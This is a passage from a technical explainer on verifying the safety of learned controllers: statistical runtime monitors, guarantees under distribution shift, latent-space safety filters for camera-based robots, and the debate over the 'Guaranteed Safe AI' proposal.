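| Robot arm with faults | 76.1 | 46.1 | 10.6 |

An alarm is evidence that the barrier is invalid, but it does not mean the system will leave the safe set. In the oscillator runs, the added disturbance made the barrier invalid, yet no run left the safe set.

For the robot, Cao and colleagues lowered the threshold early in each run to get faster alarms, which raised the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10% to 27%. None of the 30 fault-free runs triggered an alarm. If the runs were independent, that result alone would support a limit of about 10% at 95% confidence. With a constant threshold, 22.2% of the faulty runs were unsafe despite the stop.

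In several faulty runs, the alarm came too late because the arm left its workspace after 35 to 39 steps, or less than two seconds, before enough evidence had built up. If M grows by 1% per step, it takes about 300 steps to reach 20.

The limit is stricter near the boundary. While W rises at every step, each factor 1 + λδ is at most W(next state)/W(present state), because λ is at most 1/W(present state). The product of these factors is therefore at most the final W divided by the starting W. The trained monitors set W to 1 outside the safe set, so a run that starts at W = 0.5 and heads straight out scores at most 2. It cannot trigger an alarm at 20, however fast the monitor computes. A run like this can trigger that alarm only if W starts at 0.05 or lower.

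At W = 0.5, the barrier guarantees only a 50% chance of staying safe, so one exit from there is little evidence against the guarantee. A system that operates close to its limits needs a separate rule based on the distance to the boundary, such as one that uses the braking distance of the car in front of the wall. The monitor also checks only the sampled states, so it can miss a brief exit between samples.

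### When the distribution changes

Statistical guarantees can cover systems that are too complex or too poorly understood for a worst-case proof. In one case, a hundred trajectories were enough for a weak bound, while a method covering all states would have needed 10¹⁹ samples. Tests on the real machine also capture effects that nobody thought to model, provided they occur during the test.

The stated probabilities apply only to the distribution that produced the data. *When Environments Shift* (2026) makes this point about vehicles and robots that predict how others around them will move. If the others behave differently from those in the calibration data, the safety guarantee may no longer hold. Each update to a controller in training can also invalidate the guarantee by changing the distribution of trajectories. The full version of Prashant and Easwaran's work, *Scenario Generation for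 Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026), defines its constraints over the trajectories sampled at the current stage of training.

Even if the distribution of starting states changes, the unsafe share is at most c times the original bound, provided no starting state is more than c times as likely in operation as it was in the test. Suppose the test starts covered the unit disc evenly, but the starts in operation are spread evenly over the outermost 1% of the radius. This ring contains about a fiftieth of the area, so c is about 50, and a bound of 0.3% becomes about 15%.

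For the disc whose outer edge is unsafe, the actual share of unsafe starts rises from 0.1% to 5%. If operation always starts exactly on the disc's boundary circle, no finite c exists and every run fails. The engineer then has to draw the test starts from that circle to get a useful percentage.

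## When the state and the constraint are learned too

A robot that works from camera images often has no short list of physical state variables and no formula for its constraint. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) want a robot arm to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling any. Nobody can measure where each sweet lies in the bag or write down which states lead to a spill.

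They use a world model, a learned dynamics model that works on a latent state z, an internal vector computed from observations. An encoder turns camera images and joint positions into z, and a second network predicts the next z from the present one and the robot's action. People label recorded images as safe or failed, and a classifier ℓ(z) learns to give safe images positive scores and failed images negative ones. The learned constraint set is ℓ(z) ≥ 0. (The latent states of Lefringhausen and colleagues are something else, namely physical quantities that no sensor measures, in equations of a known form.)

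A proof that the physical system stays safe now has to show that

- the encoder separates safe situations from unsafe ones;
- the learned boundary matches the limit that people intended;
- the latent dynamics predict the true motion of z to within a known error;
- the certificate satisfies its inequality for the latent dynamics, with enough margin to cover that error.

The last two requirements also apply to physical states, but they are much harder to meet for z because it is so large. The Cart-Pole proof needed about 3 million regions for a state with four entries, and the robot arm's latent state has 256 × 384 = 98,304 entries.

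### Two tanks with one latent state

Suppose a camera films the heated tank and the encoder keeps only the level of the liquid. A tank at 60 °C and a tank at 85 °C with the same level then have the same z, so a latent certificate gives both the same B(z). A nonnegative value certifies the 85 °C tank, which is already above the 80 °C limit, while a negative value rejects the 60 °C tank, which is well within the limits. Training B for longer can't help, because B receives the same input in both cases. A better encoder could keep the temperature reading if the image contains a thermometer, but otherwise the robot needs another sensor.

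Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, show that this can happen even when the latent dynamics are exactly right. In a simple version of their example, the encoder keeps only the first of two coordinates:

dx₁/dt = u, dx₂/dt = 0.1x₂, z = x₁, h = 1 − x₁ − x₂.

With u = 0, a run that starts at (0, 0) has h = 1 forever. A run that starts at (0, 0.5) has h = 1 − 0.5·exp(0.1t), which turns negative after about 6.9 time units. In both runs z stays at zero, as the latent model dz/dt = u predicts. A monitor that compares predicted with observed latent motion therefore detects no error as the second run becomes unsafe. No monitor that uses only z and u can tell the two runs apart.

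Safety cannot be verified in this case because x₂ grows, does not affect z, and lowers h without limit. If x₂ decayed instead, it would stay bounded, and a margin could cover its range. If x₂ slightly affected the latent state, say through dz/dt = u + 0.01x₂, a program could recover it as (dz/dt − u)/0.01, but an error of 0.001 in dz/dt would become an error of 0.1 in x₂.

### Margins for what the encoder drops

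*Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows when a latent certificate carries over to the physical system. Let γ be the largest difference between the true and predicted velocities of z, and let G be the largest length of ∇B. If the latent model satisfies Ḃ ≥ −αB, then B never falls below −Gγ/α on the real system, provided it starts above that level. The guarantee also requires that no unsafe physical state map to a certified latent state.

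Mootz and colleagues replace this last requirement with a second margin. They call the set of physical states that share a latent state z its fiber, and pick one reference state on each fiber. The fiber defect D is the largest amount by which h, at any reachable state, falls below its value at the reference state on the same fiber. If B(z) is never higher than h at the reference state, then

h ≥ −(Gγ/α + D).

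Suppose the encoder estimates the tank's temperature from a thermal image, and the heater adds 6 °C per minute. The latent model is dz/dt = 8 − 0.1z, which settles at exactly 80 °C, so B = 80 − z satisfies the inequality with equality when α = 0.1. If γ is 0.2 °C per minute, the real z may settle at 82 °C. If the liquid can also be 1.5 °C hotter than z, it may reach 83.5 °C. To keep the liquid at or below 80 °C, the engineer has to make the latent model settle at 76.5 °C by turning the heater down to 5.65 °C per minute.

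In tests of learned encoders for a cart that balances a pole, the fiber defect indicated which encoders gave a useful bound, but the model error did not. An engineer who picks the encoder with the lowest model error may therefore pick one that gives no useful safety bound.

The invariant sets in *Safe-by-Design Learning via Energy-based Neural Networks* are also in latent coordinates. A learned decoder turns each latent state z into a predicted measurement, so the engineer has to show that every z in an invariant set decodes to a permitted measurement.

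### How often encoders merge safe and unsafe situations

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measured this in a simulated maze. A planner pushes a ball towards a goal, and a block is placed at random, with its position visible only in the camera image. A safety filter checks each proposed push and brakes if it classifies the push as unsafe. Each filter used one of three encoders: one trained to predict, one trained to predict and to recognise unsafe actions, and a separate one trained only on safety labels. Conformal calibration set each filter's threshold so that the filter should accept at most 2% of unsafe actions.

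They also built 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in the block's position, so that the same push is safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The table gives percentages.

| Encoder trained on | Unsafe actions accepted | Block collisions accepted | Pairs told apart | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 1.8 | 15.3 | 0 | 30.2 | 39 |
| Prediction and labels | 2.1 | 11.6 | 10 | 31.8 | 32 |
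| Labels only | 2.1 | 2.9 | 86 | 16.1 | 72 |

The block was visible in the images, but the encoder trained on prediction had discarded it. Moving the block changed the latent state by about a hundred-thousandth of the typical distance between scenes. An encoder can discard an object and still score well, because the model never has to predict what the encoder discards.

All three filters meet the 2% limit to within sampling error, but the first still accepts 15.3% of the unsafe pushes that the block causes. This can happen because the limit applies to all unsafe pushes together, and most of those hit walls. With the separate encoder, the planner also reached as many goals as it did without a filter.

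To measure how many safe actions a filter would have to refuse, Mootz and colleagues grouped similar latent states and actions into cells. With the first encoder, at least 96% of the safe actions shared a cell with an unsafe one. A filter that makes one decision per cell would have to refuse all of these safe actions to reject every recorded unsafe action. With the separate encoder, the share was about 45%. The results come from one maze and one world model, and the calibration used random pushes, which differ from those a planner chooses.

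### A barrier trained on labelled images

Anand and Kolathaya (2025), in *Safety Certification in the Latent space using Control Barrier Functions*, train a barrier and a controller together in the latent space of a world model. A pretrained image network, DINOv2, serves as the encoder. They fitted the latent dynamics to 50,000 transitions with random actions, then trained the barrier and the controller on about 250 trajectories. With B ≥ 0 on the safe side, the training loss penalises

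- a wrong sign of B at a labelled state;
- a fall in B that is too fast between recorded safe states, or a failure to fall between recorded unsafe ones;
- any fall in B over one step that the world model predicts under the learned controller;
- departures from a simple reference controller.

In one test system, an inverted pendulum, the safe examples were within 15 degrees of upright and turning slowly, and the unsafe examples were tilted by more than 90 degrees or turning fast. For a slowly turning pendulum, the labels therefore allow the learned boundary to lie anywhere between 15 and 90 degrees. A barrier with its edge at 60 degrees could agree with every label even if the pendulum would hit something at 30.

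The other system was a car that steers around an obstacle. Anand and Kolathaya present the results of both tests as plots. For the pendulum, one plot shows safe and unsafe latent states mostly separated, with a few points on the wrong side. Another shows trajectories that start in the unsafe region and reach the safe one. This is useful, but it is a different property from forward invariance.

Anand and Kolathaya only penalised violations of the barrier conditions at sampled states during training, and did not prove that the trained network satisfies any of the conditions. The misclassified points show that some violations remained. The stated aim was a provably correct barrier over the entire latent space, but they acknowledge that the method gives no formal guarantee.

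### Latent safety filters on robots

Nakamura and colleagues adapt the Hamilton–Jacobi value function V, which is negative wherever a failure has become unavoidable, to latent states. The classifier's score ℓ(z) replaces h(x), and the world model predicts the next state. Computing V on a grid is impossible in thousands of dimensions, so they train a network to approximate it by reinforcement learning on trajectories that the world model generates. They also discount the future slightly, which makes the training converge in theory. The filter predicts the next latent state for each proposed action. If V at that state is above a small threshold, the robot takes the proposed action. Otherwise it takes the action that a second network outputs as the safest.

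In a simulated task with two blocks that must not fall over, V turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier reported a failure only at step 28, when they had fallen. In a test on a simulated car with known equations, the filter kept the car safe from 240 of the 250 starting states where safety was possible. When trained the same way on the true state instead of images, it kept the car safe from 246, so some of the failures come from approximating V rather than from using images.

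The robot arm dataset contained 1,300 trajectories, including 150 demonstrations that spilled sweets. A deliberately poor controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs on its own and in 4 of 15 with the filter, and three of those four spills were a single sweet. The filter clearly improved the result, but if the runs were independent, the upper limit on the spill probability with the filter is still about 51% at 95% confidence. A good controller spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not interfere with it.

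The filter also worked with bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two stiffer bags of another brand. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder represented the new bags as similar to the original, while the latent dynamics still described the original. They note that the method lacks formal assurances because the world model, the classifier and the value function can each be wrong.

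Several later papers address these weaknesses:

- **Unfamiliar situations.** *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) points out that a world model can hallucinate where it lacks knowledge. Its filter also avoids latent states where the model is too uncertain. *When World Models Lie* (2026) adapts the safety analysis when predictions turn out wrong.
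- **Missing information.** Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, study cooking tasks in which colour images don't show the temperature. Their countermeasures, which include thermal and touch data, made a robot arm safer but also more cautious.
- **Abrupt interventions.** *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) uses the value function as a control barrier function, so that the filter adjusts actions smoothly instead of switching controllers.
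- **Fixed constraints.** With *AnySafe* (2025), a user can specify what to avoid at run time by supplying an image. The failure set then consists of latent states that are similar enough to it, with a calibrated threshold.
- **Unknown errors.** *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) uses conformal prediction to bound the errors of both the latent dynamics and the learned constraint, and plans with the resulting margins. Its guarantee is a probability.

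Avoiding uncertain predictions could help with the stiffer bags if the model's uncertainty rises on inputs from those bags. It cannot help with the hidden coordinate x₂, because the latent model there is exactly right, which leaves no uncertain predictions to avoid.

### Two-dimensional plots of latent states

The pendulum plot of Anand and Kolathaya uses principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, and projects every latent state onto the first two. These directions may have little to do with safety. Suppose a latent state has 100 independent, normally distributed coordinates with mean zero, where the first two have a standard deviation of 10 and the others 0.1, and the barrier is B = 0.2 − z₃. A plot of z₁ and z₂ captures 99.5% of the variance but contains no information about B. About 2.3% of the states are unsafe, and the plot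 shows them scattered evenly among the safe ones.

Even if the plot separates the two groups, the gap between them is a poor measure of distance to the boundary. The boundary has only one dimension fewer than the latent space, so its projection can cover the whole plot, and a line drawn between the groups is not the boundary. In a space of 98,304 dimensions, a step of length 1 in a random direction typically shrinks to about 0.0045 in the plot. Methods such as t-SNE, which try to keep neighbouring points together, don't preserve distances.

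Distances in the full latent space can be misleading too. In the maze, moving the block hardly changed the latent state, although it made a safe push unsafe. A more reliable calculation uses Lipschitz constants. If B has the constant L_B and the encoder has the constant L_E with respect to the physical state, a state with B = b is at least b/(L_B·L_E) away from the learned boundary, though that boundary may not be in the right place. With b = 0.5, L_B = 2 and L_E = 5, this minimum distance is 0.05 in physical units.

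### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar structure for AI systems in general. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee may instead be a bound on the probability of harm. For the tank with a thermostat, the world model is f̂, the specification is h(T) ≥ 0, and the verifier checks the boundary condition.

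The main objection is that nobody can prove the world model or the specification correct. Dickson (2024) makes a similar argument in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that a proof applies to a formal model, not to the physical world. The straight line fitted to the tank's readings is one such model. The specification is even harder to prove correct when it has to express something like "do no harm to people". If engineers learn it from labelled examples, its boundary can be as arbitrary as the pendulum's between 15 and 90 degrees.

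Supporters of the proposal accept that the guarantee is relative to the model, but argue that the model doesn't have to be exact as long as it allows for everything the real system might do. It can include many hypotheses and represent its own uncertainty. Experts can also inspect an explicit model and specification, unlike the weights of a large network, and debate particular assumptions. During operation, a monitor can compare predictions with observations and switch to a simple backup controller when they don't match.

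This reply is convincing for systems like the tank. An engineer who doesn't know the reaction rate can assume an upper limit for it, prove safety for every rate up to that limit, and check the limit by experiment. It is less convincing for a bag of sweets, where nobody knows which quantities to bound. The backup controller also depends on a monitor that can detect the failure in advance. In the example with the hidden coordinate, the predictions and observations of z agree perfectly, so the monitor would never trigger the handover.
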